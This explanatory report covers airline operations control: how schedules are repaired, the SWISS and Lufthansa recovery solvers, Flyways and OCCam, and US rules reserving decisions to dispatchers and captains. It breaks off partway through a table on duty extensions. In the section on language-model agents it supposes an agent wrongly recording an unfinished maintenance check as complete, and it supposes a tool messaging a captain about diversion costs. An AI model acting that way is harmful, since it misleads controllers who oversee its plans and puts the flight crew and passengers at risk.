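# Gates, escalation and human sign-off for AI recommendations in airline operations control

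## How an airline operations control centre repairs a disrupted schedule

An airline's operations control centre runs the flight schedule on the day of operation. Planners build the schedule months ahead, and the control centre takes it over shortly before departure. It monitors the schedule and repairs it when weather, a technical fault, a sick pilot or a blocked runway prevents flights from running as planned. The repair, called a recovery plan, is a set of delays, cancellations, aircraft swaps, crew changes and passenger rebookings that gets aircraft, crews and passengers back to where they are scheduled to be.

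Software now proposes some of these plans. An airline that uses it must decide which proposals can be carried out directly, which must first pass a stated check (a gate), and which need a named person's approval (a sign-off). Those choices have to fit the way the control centre already divides its decisions and the time available to make them.

### Who sits in the centre

*Airline Disruption Management* (Fogaça, Henriqson and colleagues, 2022) is one of the most detailed public accounts of an airline control centre. It is based on more than 240 hours of observation at a Brazilian airline with around 900 flights a day and just over 100 aircraft. About 100 people worked in the centre, in 13 specialities and four shifts.

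Dispatchers plan each flight's route and fuel, and under US rules they share legal responsibility for the flight with the captain. In the Brazilian centre, one dispatcher released five or six flights an hour. Dispatchers also adjust the plan for any broken equipment the aircraft may legally fly with. For example, an aircraft with a faulty anti-ice system can still fly, but only on a route or at an altitude where no icing is forecast.

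The maintenance desk decides whether a fault can wait, within the manufacturer's limits, and can commit an aircraft to a sequence of flights that ends at a base with the right parts. The crew desk decides who flies over the next 48 hours and when to use a reserve crew. The passenger desk finds seats, hotels and buses. The other desks feed into the aircraft desk, which has six controllers and two supervisors per shift and decides which aircraft operates each flight and which flights leave late. A supervisor checks these plans against the rest of the network. The duty manager oversees all the desks and must approve drastic measures, such as cancelling several flights at once or accepting severe delays.

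This airline already had a rough hierarchy of authority, but many decisions never went through it. Fogaça and colleagues saw desks settle matters locally without validation from the aircraft desk, and sometimes without reporting them, trusting each speciality to do its job.

Access to the computer systems also limits what each desk can do. *Socio-Technical Agent-Based Modelling of Decision-Making in an Airline Operational Control Center* (Koch, 2021) describes how this works at KLM Cityhopper, the regional subsidiary of the Dutch airline KLM. Everyone in the centre can read the main operational system, but only the aircraft and crew desks can change it, and only the commercial desk can change passenger bookings. A duty manager for the wider KLM network mediates when the three desks disagree.

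Airlines organise their control centres differently. Air France and China Eastern run a separate control centre for their hub airports, while American Airlines and Qatar Airways include catering, ground handling and social media staff in one large centre.

### How one late aircraft spreads its delay

KLM Cityhopper's aircraft fly six to nine flights a day, so a late arrival in the morning has a long afternoon to work through. A simple rule governs how much of it survives each stop:

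departure delay = max(0, arrival delay − (scheduled ground time − minimum ground time))

Only slack in the time on the ground absorbs a delay. In a rotation from Koch's case study, the aircraft leaves Amsterdam at 06:45, reaches London City at 07:50, leaves again at 08:25 and lands back in Amsterdam at 09:30. The rest of the numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose staff need at least 30 minutes to turn the aircraft round, which leaves five minutes of slack in the scheduled stop. If the aircraft reaches London an hour late, the return flight leaves 55 minutes late and lands at 10:25. A passenger with a 10:20 connection misses it unless controllers hold that flight too, which passes the delay to a second aircraft.

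The same aircraft and crew are then due to fly one more round trip, with 40 minutes on the ground before each departure. Each stop absorbs ten minutes of the delay, so the last flight would land 35 minutes late. If the schedule left the crew only 30 minutes before the end of their legal flight duty period (the span from reporting for duty to the end of the last flight), that flight no longer fits. The crew is by then at an outlying airport, probably one without reserve crew, and the hour's delay that morning has left the aircraft stranded by lunchtime. Controllers needed to notice the problem before the crew left Amsterdam.

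Small time savings early on therefore matter a lot. In a practice the Brazilian airline called "priority operations", a supervisor in the centre ordered nearly all staff at an outlying airport, including ticket sellers, to help turn round one aircraft. Interviewees said this saved up to ten minutes on a 30-minute stop. Saving ten minutes in London would get the crew in the example home five minutes within their limit. But while everyone is at the aircraft, nobody updates flight statuses or checks in the next flight, and the centre gets less warning of the next problem.

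### The recovery actions, and which can be undone

*Disruption Management in Airline Operations* (Rodrigues, Turoboś and colleagues, 2025) sorts the usual actions by what they change: the flights, the crews and spare aircraft, or the passengers' journeys. How long an action stays reversible matters more when deciding how much checking it deserves. The right-hand column below is inferred from how the operation works, not taken from a published rule, and the exact moments will differ between airlines.

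| Action | What it costs the network | How long controllers can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Delay a flight | Slack, crew hours, connections | They can revise the departure time until the aircraft leaves; minutes already lost stay lost |
| Cancel a flight | Seats on other flights, hotels, an aircraft or crew in the wrong place | Until the aircraft, crew or passengers have moved on to something else |
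| Swap aircraft | Changes to gates, loading and later maintenance | Easily before fuelling and boarding; after that only by unloading |
| Call a reserve crew | A buffer for the rest of the day | Until the crew reports and its duty time starts |
| Divert or turn back | Passengers and aircraft in the wrong city | While fuel and position leave a choice; landing ends it |
| Rebook passengers | Seats that others may need | Until someone takes the old seat or the new flight departs |

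Controllers can also postpone maintenance, fly an aircraft empty to where they need it, or carry crew as passengers to another airport. Each maintenance deferral frees an aircraft today, but enough of them leave several aircraft due for repair at the same time.

The crew desk in the Brazilian centre tried to conserve its reserve crews. It preferred to extend an arriving crew that still had legal hours left rather than call one from standby, which might need 90 minutes to reach the airport. One evening, Fogaça and colleagues watched the centre cancel a flight that was on time and ready to leave the hub. The airline put the flight's passengers, over 100 of them, in a hotel and sent the aircraft with a fresh crew to an airport an hour away, where it flew a series of flights for more than 500 people. The cancellation must have looked like a mistake from the departure gate, but it was a good decision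 judged by the number of passengers served. It became irreversible within the hour.

### The decision window

The decision window is the time between learning of a disruption and the moment a given recovery option is lost. One disruption usually has several windows. Koch's case study, which he chose with KLM Cityhopper's own controllers, begins at 07:10 with the London flight about halfway across the North Sea, when London City closes because of a blocked runway. The centre has six options:

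- circle until the airport reopens
- land at an alternative airport such as Southend or Norwich, wait there and then continue
- land there and exchange the outbound and return passengers by bus
- land there, bus the passengers onward and fly back empty
- turn back and cancel the round trip
- turn back and try again later

The aircraft can circle only while its fuel lasts, and turning back makes less sense with every minute it flies towards London. If the controllers are still comparing costs at 07:50, they have fewer options.

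In Brazil the researchers saw a similar real case. Bad weather had closed several airports, and a captain was diverting to one near his destination, from which passengers could continue by road. This was sensible for that flight, but the crew was close to its daily limit and would have had to rest for 12 hours after landing, in a town with no accommodation left. The airline also needed the aircraft at its hub for four more flights that night. The aircraft desk asked for the flight to return to the hub as soon as it learned of the problem; even a better plan would have been useless after the aircraft had landed.

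A little arithmetic shows when it pays to wait. Suppose an acceptable plan available now costs €40,000, a better one would cost €30,000, and the fallback if the window closes costs €100,000 (all invented figures). With p as the chance that the window closes during the search, waiting is worthwhile only if

(1 − p) × 30,000 + p × 100,000 < 40,000

which holds when p is below one in seven. A quarter off the bill does not justify much of a gamble when missing the window more than doubles it.

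Acting at once is not always best, because waiting sometimes gives controllers new information. In Koch's simulation, a call to London City to ask when it expected to reopen added two of the six options, and the simulated controllers often chose one of them. According to Fogaça and colleagues' summary, *Airline disruption management* (Kohl, Larsen and colleagues, 2007) also describes centres that choose a solution and then wait for the right moment to carry it out. But controllers seldom know exactly when it will be too late to act. In the Brazilian centre, estimates of how long a repair would take were often too vague to plan around.

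### How controllers decide

Peter Bruce, who studied controllers in Australia and the Asia-Pacific region, found early on that this work is hard to research. Bruce and Gray (2004) report in *Using Simulations to Investigate decision-making in Airline Operations* that they first tried questionnaires and observation at one airline. Controllers could not or would not answer questions in the middle of a disruption, and some disruptions outlasted the shift. So the researchers built a simulation with a laminated chart of a fictitious airline's day and three problems of rising difficulty. As the controller thought aloud, a researcher supplied new faults and gave the answers that other desks would have given. They ran it with 52 controllers in five centres.

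Bruce and Gray's preliminary finding was that controllers' earlier jobs influenced which problem they tackled first. Former crew schedulers went to the crew problem, and former ground staff looked at airport congestion. Fogaça and colleagues looked for the same bias but could not confirm it, which they attribute to the mix of backgrounds in the team. The results may differ because Bruce and Gray tested people alone in a simulation, while the Brazilian controllers in the other study worked side by side. One of Bruce and Gray's participants could not solve a scenario without his co-workers. A person who approves a computer's plan alone is in the same position as the simulation's participants, so the bias may well return.

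Fogaça and colleagues interpret their observations using the recognition-primed decision model, psychologist Gary Klein's theory of expert judgement. In this model, an expert recognises the situation as a familiar type, thinks of an action that usually works, imagines carrying it out, and acts if she foresees no problems, without listing and comparing the options. The researchers rarely saw a completely new solution; controllers combined and adapted old ones. Richters, Schraagen and Heerkens (2015) studied unfamiliar problems in *Assessing the structure of non-routine decision processes in airline operations control*. According to Fogaça and colleagues, they found that controllers sometimes divided these into smaller, familiar ones.

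Fogaça and colleagues also report that an earlier study by Igbo found controllers saw the rules as more negotiable when a disruption was large and severe, which is when an airline would most want them followed. *Design of support systems for cognitive work in airline operations* names time constraints as a major factor in which decision strategy people adopt, and concludes that no single form of computer support suits every situation. Fatigue also matters. One interviewee in Brazil said that after a six-hour shift on a bad day, the incoming team could sometimes see solutions that the outgoing team could not.

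Most of this evidence is several years old and describes people working with little advice from machines. Akhtar (2026), a working dispatcher, points out in the conceptual paper *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Airline Operational Control Centers* that researchers have not yet extended this research to ask whether a computer's recommendation becomes one more input to the discussion or locks in the controller's first impression.

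### Crew planning weeks ahead and crew recovery on the day

Airlines use crew software at two different moments, and success at one is little evidence of success at the other. At KLM Cityhopper, planners first build anonymous sequences of flights lasting up to five days. Every Monday they assign these to named crew members for four weeks ahead, in line with the collective labour agreement. Until the day before the flight, staff adjust the roster for illness and other absences. The planning software has hours to search, most of the crew are available, and planners can run it again if the result is poor.

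On the day of operations, crew controllers start from where crew members are and how many hours they can still legally work. One controller handles the current day, and a second repairs the problems that day's changes cause over the next three days. They try to make as few further changes as possible while keeping some crew in reserve, whereas the original roster was built to keep costs low.

In 2007, Kohl and colleagues saw little reason to expect that airlines would automate disruption management as far as they had automated crew and fleet scheduling, because goals and facts keep shifting while people work on the problem. They had practical experience, as their 2004 report describes: their project had installed an early prototype of a support system covering several resources at a major airline. Computing has advanced a great deal in the almost twenty years since their forecast, but their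 reasoning still applies to the control rooms that Fogaça and colleagues observed.

### Three kinds of software that may advise

A solver searches for the cheapest plan that satisfies a list of constraints. Rodrigues and colleagues built one that represents the schedule as a network in which each point is an airport at a given time and each link is a flight or a wait on the ground. It chooses paths for aircraft and crews together, subject to crew legality, maintenance and airport slots, and a second module then finds seats for the passengers. The developers report that it finishes within operational decision windows and that its plans cost less than manual recovery, but they were evaluating their own product. KLM Cityhopper had a solver called Sentry for disruptions on the day and two other tools for preparing the next day. The quality of a solver's plan depends on its constraints and data,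 so it can send a crew to a full hotel if the data don't show that the hotel is full.

Statistical predictors estimate something uncertain, such as the chance that a flight arrives late or has to circle before landing, but they do not propose a plan. Akhtar cites a comparison in which the best delay models reached an accuracy of around 0.90. However, researchers have mostly validated such models on historical records, and there is little published evidence on how dispatchers use the forecasts when they release a flight. An airline can use its own records to measure the share of flights that a predictor gets wrong.

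Language-model agents are the newest of the three. They are programs that use a language model to read and write ordinary text, and they can call other systems. An agent might read a mechanic's message, look up the crew's remaining hours, start the solver and draft a rebooking. Airlines have published very little about how these agents perform in a live control centre, and Rodrigues and colleagues' catalogue of methods includes machine learning but no language-model agents. The agents are likely to make different errors from the other two tools, such as misreading a message, inventing a fact or calling the wrong system. How much harm these errors do depends largely on the agent's permissions. At KLM Cityhopper, only two desks can change the operational schedule, so an agent with either desk's login could make changes that most people in the control centre cannot.

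## What recovery software recommends and how controllers use it

In 2019 Google and the Lufthansa Group, which owns several European airlines, began building the Operations Decision Support Suite, software that helps controllers repair disrupted schedules. Controllers at Swiss International Air Lines (SWISS), a Lufthansa subsidiary, use it every day, and the group is extending it to its other airlines. Davies, Duque and colleagues (2026) describe its mathematics and report three years of usage figures in *Decision Support for Schedule Recovery at Lufthansa Group Airlines*. They all worked for Google or Lufthansa's airlines, so the reported savings are the developers' own numbers, but they are fairly open about the difficulties.

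### Two solvers with different deadlines

Same-day disruption needs an answer in minutes. A solver called the IrrOptimizer (from "irregular operations", the industry's term for disruption) handles it. The solver can delay or cancel flights, swap aircraft, drop a maintenance visit, change crews and rebook passengers.

A quick repair usually leaves a schedule that works but costs more than it should. A second solver, the Schedule Optimizer, then looks for savings. It can run overnight, when most aircraft are parked or on predictable long-haul flights and few new disruptions occur. It has fewer options than the first solver. It can change which aircraft and crew operate a flight, but it cannot cancel or retime the flight or drop a maintenance visit. It finds savings even after a quiet day, because a new, recently serviced aircraft may burn as much as 10% less fuel than an older one of the same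 type.

If the Schedule Optimizer minimised operating costs alone, it would leave no slack in the most efficient aircraft's day. The developers therefore added a penalty that depends on the time between flights. It favours gaps with a few spare minutes, which absorb small delays, and very long gaps, which let an aircraft take over several flights from one that has broken down. A gap of an hour or two scores badly because it is longer than small delays require but too short to make the aircraft useful as a spare.

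### How three departments' plans become one

The SWISS control centre has separate departments for aircraft, passengers and crew, and the IrrOptimizer has a subproblem for each. A shared list of candidates links the subproblems. A candidate is one possible version of a flight, with a departure and arrival time, an aircraft type and, where it matters, the previous flight that must use the same aircraft. In a recovery plan, each flight is either assigned one candidate or cancelled.

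The aircraft subproblem assigns a particular aircraft to each chosen candidate. It must leave enough time on the ground, which depends on the incoming flight, the outgoing flight and the aircraft type. A change of terminal or passengers with a lot of cabin baggage will lengthen the stop. The costs are operating costs such as fuel, plus a penalty for each missed maintenance visit.

In the passenger subproblem, the solver looks for a route for every reservation and keeps families and tour groups together. Connection times vary by passenger, with more time for someone who must queue at immigration and less for a frequent flyer with access to a priority security lane. The solver assigns costs to delays, cabin changes and cancelled journeys, which together make up the largest part of a plan's total cost.

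The crew subproblem fills every role on every flight with qualified people, within the limits on duty and rest. It matters mainly because it rules out plans that can't be crewed within those limits. It adds very little to the total, because developers typically give each change to a crew member's roster a small penalty, which only decides between plans that are otherwise equally good.

The IrrOptimizer adds up the three costs and searches for the lowest total:

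minimise Σₚ Σⱼ cₚⱼ yₚⱼ

p is a subproblem and j is one of its possible partial plans, such as a complete assignment of crews. The partial plan's cost is cₚⱼ, and yₚⱼ is 1 if the solver chooses it and 0 if not. The solver must choose exactly one partial plan for each subproblem, and all three must use the same candidates, so it can't combine a crew plan for an 11:00 departure with a passenger plan for 10:00.

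Suppose the aircraft for a 10:00 flight with 150 passengers will arrive an hour late. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Version of the flight | Aircraft | Passengers | Crew | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave at 10:00 with another aircraft | €9,000 | €0 | €200 | €9,200 |
| Leave at 11:00 with the late aircraft | €2,000 | €6,000 | €0 | €8,000 |
| Cancel | €3,000 | €60,000 | €500 | €63,500 |

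The solver recommends the delay. The passenger department, looking only at its own column, would have asked for the other aircraft.

A real schedule has too many partial plans to list, so the IrrOptimizer generates them as it goes, using a method called column generation. It starts with some rough partial plans and calculates a value for each candidate that reflects how much the whole plan would gain or lose by using it. For each subproblem, it then looks for a new partial plan that would lower the total based on those values, adds any it finds and recalculates the values. To save time, it first considers only candidates close to the current plan. It widens the search around delayed flights, and widens it everywhere if it stops making progress.

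The search almost always ends because time runs out. Controllers get the best plan the solver could find in that time, which Davies and colleagues do not expect to be the cheapest. This is a sensible compromise when controllers have a few minutes to decide, but it means that a controller who thinks she has spotted a cheaper plan may well be right.

### Crew rules, and why the solver may cancel any flight

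The crew rules of the Lufthansa Group's airlines fill several books. They differ between airlines and between groups of crew at the same airline, and some change every year or two. The developers wrote only the most basic rules into the solver, such as the rule that each flight needs enough people in each role. Each airline codes the rest itself and sends them with its request as a small program. When the solver evaluates a sequence of flights for a crew, it runs this program to check whether the sequence is legal and to calculate its cost.

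The Schedule Optimizer applies the crew check after assigning aircraft. If no legal crew assignment fits, it bars that combination of aircraft and flights and tries again. Each rejection rules out only a small fraction of the possibilities, so an unrestricted search would take impractically long. The solver therefore starts close to the existing schedule, for which it already has a legal crew plan, and gradually allows more changes of aircraft type. It therefore also finds plans with few changes first, which are easier for controllers to carry out.

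Crew law works as a hard constraint, a limit that no cost saving can outweigh. But if someone codes a rule wrongly in the airline's program, or forgets to update it after a new labour agreement, the program checks every plan against the wrong rule.

The IrrOptimizer also treats every future flight as cancellable, including flights an airline would never cancel. Otherwise, one contradictory record, such as an aircraft listed at two airports at once, could make the whole problem unsolvable, and controllers would get no help with any of the other flights. Cancelling every flight still to depart breaks none of the model's rules, so a valid plan always exists. The model penalizes cancellation heavily, so the solver normally cancels only the flights it cannot fit and plans the rest.

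A proposed cancellation may therefore be a worthwhile trade-off, like the Brazilian airline's cancellation at its hub, or a sign that the flight's data contradict each other and somebody needs to sort them out by hand. Davies and colleagues count the second case as an advantage because it shows users where to look, but a controller in a hurry could mistake it for advice. It would make sense to check the flight's data before debating whether to cancel the flight.

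### What SWISS controllers did with the recommendations

Between January 2022 and January 2025, SWISS used the Schedule Optimizer on 1,038 days, more than nine days in ten. Controllers published its results as the official plan 6,797 times, six or seven times a day. They also accepted 222,714 changes that the suite's solvers had suggested, an average of about 33 per published result. These made up 26% of all the changes controllers made and affected about a quarter of the flights SWISS operated.

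Davies and colleagues' 26% is the software's share of all the changes controllers made, including roughly 630,000 that controllers worked out themselves. It is not an acceptance rate, which can't be calculated because the paper does not report how many suggestions controllers rejected. The 26% would be the same if the solvers made 230,000 suggestions and controllers accepted 97% of them, in which case they might not have reviewed them closely, or if the solvers made 900,000 and controllers accepted a quarter. The figure does show that controllers use the software routinely and still make about three in four changes without it.

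These numbers are of little use for judging recovery during a live disruption. They end in January 2025, and SWISS only began using the passenger part of the IrrOptimizer in February. The Schedule Optimizer accounts for the vast majority of the savings: 8.5 million Swiss francs in fuel, landing, parking and handling costs by January 2025, along with 14.7 kilotons of carbon dioxide. The money came from improving the schedule for the coming days, largely work that can run overnight, and very little of it came from handling disruptions on the day. The savings average about 1,250 francs per published result, so the airline loses very little when a controller rejects a typical one. The developers' larger figure of €30 million a year is a projection for the whole Lufthansa Group.

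The evidence for live recovery is an anecdote. Shortly before the official launch, a long-haul aircraft needed unexpected maintenance. A project member who happened to be in the control centre suggested comparing the solver's plan with that of a controller with over ten years' experience. The solver's plan was more than USD 200,000 cheaper.

However, the suite's own costing tool scored both plans. A solver that minimises cost by a particular measure will usually beat a person on that measure, even if the measure is wrong. The estimate also assumed that every passenger would claim full compensation. Davies and colleagues call the tool well calibrated, but nobody can yet check this fully against what the airline pays out, because passengers have several years to claim under EU rules. A fairer test would choose many disruptions in advance and price both plans afterwards from the actual bills.

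SWISS used to wait until passengers reached a hub such as Zurich before rebooking a missed connection. It now rebooks them as soon as the problem becomes apparent, so it can still send them through a different hub. The financial effect of this change is less clear than the change itself. Acting earlier also means relying more on a forecast. If the late flight makes up time, the airline may have moved people who would have caught their connection.

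### Where a recommendation can be wrong

Lufthansa's airlines keep crew records, maintenance plans and bookings in separate databases. Suppose one of them shows that an aircraft departed halfway through its scheduled maintenance. The mechanics may have finished early, or they may have abandoned the job, in which case the aircraft must return to a maintenance base. If the solver's data wrongly show the work as complete, the solver may plan two days of flights for an aircraft that should be in the hangar. If the data wrongly show it as unfinished, the solver takes an airworthy aircraft out of service. Both plans would look consistent on the controller's screen.

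Davies and colleagues report that about 20 developers spent four years preparing the data and building the screens people use to reconcile it, while five built the solvers. Rodrigues and colleagues, whose recovery solver is a research system, name incompatible IT systems as a reason few control centres have adopted such tools.

Correct data can go out of date while people are checking a plan. Airways' *The Software Behind Airline Recovery* (2026) gives the example of a replacement aircraft. The crew desk checks whether the proposed crew is allowed to operate the revised flight, while dispatchers assess the new aircraft in current conditions. If conditions change in the meantime, both need to check again. If they check different versions of the plan, each may approve its own part even though the parts don't work together.

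SWISS controllers sometimes alter a proposed plan before using it because of information the system does not yet have. Davies and colleagues give no examples, but a controller might, for instance, have just learned by telephone that a hotel is full.

The passenger costs are partly guesswork. Regulations set some, such as compensation. The developers add an estimate of the future revenue lost when annoyed customers switch airlines, and they calibrate the costs by hand with controllers.

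In the invented example above, suppose the €6,000 passenger cost of the delay consists of €4,500 for rebooking and meals and €1,500 for lost goodwill, at €10 for each of the 150 passengers. If the airline sets goodwill at €20 instead, the delay costs €9,500 in total, and the solver recommends using the other aircraft, which costs €9,200. The recommendation changes once goodwill exceeds €18 a passenger, and airlines probably can't measure goodwill that precisely. Controllers make the same kind of guess by instinct, so this is no reason to distrust the software in general. But when two plans are within a few percent of each other, their order may depend mostly on the guess, and a controller who prefers the second has no strong reason to defer to the ranking.

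Crew costs have the opposite problem because they carry so little weight. The solver probably scores a comfortable legal roster only slightly better than an exhausting legal one. If a tired pilot calls in sick the next day, that cost does not appear in today's total.

Controllers at SWISS working by hand changed at most 20 rotations (the sequences of flights that aircraft fly), while the suite regularly changes more than 100 at once, spread over three days. Before SWISS had the suite, one controller spent a full shift each day preparing the next day's aircraft assignments. The controller spent most of that shift fixing problems such as missed maintenance, and usually took the first workable solution.

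Davies and colleagues argue that no person could weigh all the relevant factors across dozens of aircraft and several days. This is a good reason to use the software, but it also means that a controller cannot check a plan by redoing the work. Reviewing 100 changed rotations for one minute each would take an hour and forty minutes, and would still miss problems that arise only when the changes are combined. Controllers therefore need a different kind of check before approving a large plan.

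The developers did not measure whether these plans hold up better when things go wrong, because too many other factors affect punctuality. They rely mainly on feedback from controllers. If the penalties leave too little slack in the schedule, controllers will probably find out on a day when they need more.

The suite may sometimes give no recommendation, because it runs its heaviest calculations on a service shared with other Google projects. When the service is overloaded, it stops some jobs, and which ones it stops depends partly on whether a person is waiting for the answer. Failures should therefore be rare for controllers, but they still need to be able to repair the schedule by hand.

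### Advice on one flight at a time

Alaska Airlines uses a much narrower tool called Flyways, which suggests routes to dispatchers. Dispatchers rarely had time to plan a route from scratch and usually picked one from a short menu (Kahn, 2021, *Alaska Airlines pioneers A.I. to plan flight routes, saving fuel and time*). Flyways predicts the weather and the positions of other aircraft along the way. It shows the dispatcher any custom route it finds that would save fuel, and the dispatcher accepts or declines it.

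According to Flying's *Alaska Airlines Optimizes Traffic Flow Using Artificial Intelligence*, Flyways found a possible saving on 64% of the airline's mainline flights during a trial, and dispatchers accepted 32% of its recommendations. The 32% is an acceptance rate, unlike the 26% at SWISS, so the two figures are not comparable.

Pasha Saleh, then the airline's director of flight operations, gave Kahn two reasons for refusals. The software might recommend a route through what looks like a dangerous storm because it predicts that the storm will clear in time, and a dispatcher may not want to take that chance. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, also prefers certain routes, and dispatchers know it may reject a more efficient alternative. The first reason is a judgement about risk, while the second is more like a missing fact that the developers could in principle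 add. Neither account reports how the refused routes would have turned out, so the 32% doesn't show whether dispatchers were being prudent or stubborn.

Alaska Airlines expected controllers to accept more of Flyways' suggestions as they got used to the software. A later statement by the airline gives no acceptance rate, but reports that Flyways found options for 55% of flights, cut fuel use by 3 to 5% on flights longer than four hours, and saved over 1.2 million gallons in a year. The airline burned about 750 million gallons a year before the pandemic, so the saving is probably under 0.2% of its fuel.

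Rose (2026) reports in *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* that Flyways was still in use in August 2026. Its developer also works with Delta and United. The head of Alaska's control centre told Rose that dispatchers were sceptical at first, and that the airline had to convince them the tool was an aid and would not "run rogue". They came round fairly quickly once they saw results.

A dispatcher reviewing a Flyways suggestion considers one flight and one alternative route. The direct effects of a bad choice are mostly limited to that flight, and the dispatcher can revise the route several times in the last two hours before departure. None of this is true of a plan that changes 100 rotations. Alaska's dispatchers evidently used their own judgement, but this is weak evidence that a controller would do the same with a network-wide plan.

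OCCam, a commercial product, is closer to the IrrOptimizer. It considers aircraft, crew, passengers and maintenance together and, according to Biometric Update's *SITA buys AI platform to optimize airline operations*, ranks workable plans. SITA, a technology supplier to airlines and airports, bought OCCam's developer, Big Blue Analytics, in June 2026. News Ghana's *SITA Buys Big Blue Analytics To Cut Airline Disruption* reports that OCCam had been in live airline operations for about six years.

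OCCam also records controllers' decisions and their outcomes, according to Military Aerospace's *SITA acquires Big Blue Analytics to expand airline disruption recovery capabilities*. An airline could use these records to calculate the acceptance rate missing for SWISS and to check whether the plans its controllers rejected were worse. The press reports give neither result.

They do repeat SITA's claim that airlines using OCCam have cut disruption costs by up to 30%. The claim needs some care because the reported figures are inconsistent. eGlobal Travel Media reports annual disruption costs of USD 70–80 million for an airline with just over 100 aircraft, and savings of USD 20–30 million from a cut of 25 to 30%, but 30% of USD 80 million is only USD 24 million.

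### Language-model agents are mostly still announcements

On 6 October 2026 Jeppesen ForeFlight, a supplier of flight-planning software, presented AI agents for its Airflow platform. One of them, Augmented Ops Control, is among the newest and most specific agent products for operations control. It evaluates possible responses when an aircraft or crew is disrupted. The agents can take fatigue, reserve crews, cost and crew connections into account. They show the reasoning behind their recommendations and leave it to people to act.

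AVweb's *Jeppesen ForeFlight Expands AI Into Airline Operations* does not specify whether a language model runs these agents. Jeppesen ForeFlight was still looking for airlines to join a development phase and expected a broader release in early 2027, so there are no results from a control centre to assess yet.

SITA's plans are at a similar stage. eGlobal Travel Media reports that the company is developing language-model and agent features to go with OCCam's solver, with the aim of automating routine recovery and making complex systems easier for staff to use. Military Aerospace mentions natural-language interfaces only as possible future work. On 26 October 2026 SITA also agreed to buy Flightscape, a family of crew, flight-planning and operations software that SITA says more than 90 airlines use daily. Airways reports that the parties expect to close the sale in the first half of 2027. SITA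 would then own many of the systems that an agent would need to read from and write to.

*As Storm Grounds Flights, Airlines Turn to AI to Handle Disruptions Better*, a January 2026 PYMNTS article, claims that Air France-KLM, Emirates and United have begun relying on AI, including generative AI, to make operational decisions faster. Its examples are more modest than that claim. Air France-KLM has a shared platform for building generative AI applications, and Emirates expects its AI to help staff find information and draft replies. United's planners use AI to assess the knock-on effects of a disruption, though the type of AI is unclear, and its passengers can rebook through a chat program. The article gives no figures on how often controllers use these tools or how often the tools are wrong.

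Agents that deal with passengers seem closer to routine use. Travel Daily Media's *Amadeus report reveals AI opportunities for airlines* (2026) describes a report that Amadeus, a travel technology company, produced with support from Microsoft. Amadeus has tested agents that rebook passengers by telephone and considers them ready for production. Icelandair and Southwest have only "explored" agents that monitor the preparation of an aircraft between flights.

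A Microsoft executive quoted by Fast Company Middle East expected most airlines to move from exploring AI agents to deploying them over the following 18 months. Microsoft would benefit if that forecast came true, but even this forecast implies that most airlines had not deployed agents by the middle of 2026.

Research is also at an early stage. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes language-model assistants for flight operations as proposals. In one of its examples, a language model decides the landing order of arriving aircraft, and in experiments it reduced both conflicts and total delay. Air traffic controllers normally do this task, and it doesn't involve repairing an airline's crew schedules or aircraft rotations.

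If airlines put language-model agents in front of their solvers, the agents will probably spend much of their time turning messages into data. Suppose a mechanic writes that he has stopped a check and released the aircraft until tomorrow, and the agent records the check as complete. The solver then produces a low-cost plan that keeps the aircraft flying for two more days. The plan passes the crew-rule program because the crews are legal, and it meets the maintenance constraint because the check is recorded as complete. A controller could catch the mistake by reading the mechanic's message, but not by studying the plan.

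## Which decisions the rules reserve for a named person

An airline may use software to prepare almost any operational decision, but for a few decisions aviation law specifies who must agree, regardless of whether software or a controller drew up the plan. In the United States, the main ones are releasing a flight, deviating from the rules in an emergency, extending a crew's duty time and returning an aircraft to service after maintenance. European law reserves much the same decisions but leaves more of them to the captain alone.

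### Releasing a flight in the United States

Operational control is the authority to start, conduct and end a flight. Each US airline is responsible for it as a company, but federal regulations also make two individuals answerable for every scheduled flight. In the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations, *Subpart T—Flight Operations* makes the captain and the dispatcher jointly responsible for planning, delaying and releasing a domestic flight (section 121.533). The dispatcher must also monitor the flight and cancel or replan it if either the dispatcher or the captain thinks it cannot operate safely as planned. Section 121.535 sets nearly identical rules for international flights.

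The pilot in command and the dispatcher record their agreement in the dispatch release. Section 121.663, *Responsibility for dispatch release* (eCFR), allows them to sign it only if they both believe that the flight can be made safely. Either of them can therefore stop the flight, however much money it would save elsewhere in the network. Even if a solver establishes that a flight is legal and cheap, both people must still believe it is safe before they sign.

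A dispatcher may let someone else sign the release for a particular flight, but she may not delegate her authority to dispatch. A program could probably fill in the form, and perhaps even attach her signature once she has decided, but it could not decide for her. It also could not qualify as a dispatcher, because Part 65 of the regulations requires a certificate, and applicants must be at least 23 years old and pass a written and a practical test.

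Section 121.663 sets no minimum time for the review. A dispatcher at the Brazilian airline handled five or six flights an hour, which left 10 to 12 minutes for each. If software did most of the planning and the airline gave her 20 flights an hour, she would have three minutes for each, and the signed release would not show that the review was shorter.

For charters and other unscheduled flights, the airline's director of operations takes the dispatcher's place. The director may delegate the work of starting, diverting and ending flights, but remains responsible for it. The airline must list in its manual each person who may exercise operational control.

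### Emergencies, and pressure from the ground

In an emergency that needs an immediate decision, the captain may do whatever she considers necessary and may depart from the regulations as far as safety requires. A dispatcher who learns of the emergency while the aircraft is in flight must tell the captain, find out what she has decided and have the decision recorded. He may declare an emergency and act on his own only if he cannot reach her. FAA (2010) confirmed that a dispatcher cannot declare an emergency in flight against the captain's decision. Anyone who uses these powers must keep air traffic control informed and report in writing any deviation from the rules.

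If software recommends a diversion, it can at most inform this exchange, and even that can do harm. An FAA advisory circular on operational control cites a recommendation by the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, that airlines should not suggest continuing a flight to protect their schedules. The recommendation followed the crash of Alaska Airlines Flight 261 off California in January 2000, which killed all 88 people on board. A worn part in the tail caused the crash, but the investigators also found that the airline's dispatch staff appeared to have tried to persuade the crew, who had reported a jammed stabiliser, to continue to San Francisco instead of diverting to Los Angeles.

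A recovery tool that messages the cockpit could put the same pressure on a crew without anyone intending it. For example, it might tell a captain dealing with a fault that diverting will cost €30,000 more than carrying on, which the captain doesn't need to know.

### Extending a crew's duty time

On a bad day, controllers probably run into the limit on flight duty periods more often than any other legal limit. In the US, *14 C.F.R. § 117.19* lets the captain and the airline together extend the crew's flight duty period by up to two hours if unforeseen circumstances arise before takeoff. They may not exceed the cumulative limits, such as 60 hours of flight duty in any 168 consecutive hours. They may extend a crew member's duty by more than 30 minutes only once before that crew member has had a rest of at least 30 hours.

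Suppose a crew's normal limit is 20:00, the crew is within its cumulative limits, and it has not used a long extension since its last 30-hour rest.

| Expected end of duty | What the captain and airline may agree before takeoff | Report to the FAA |
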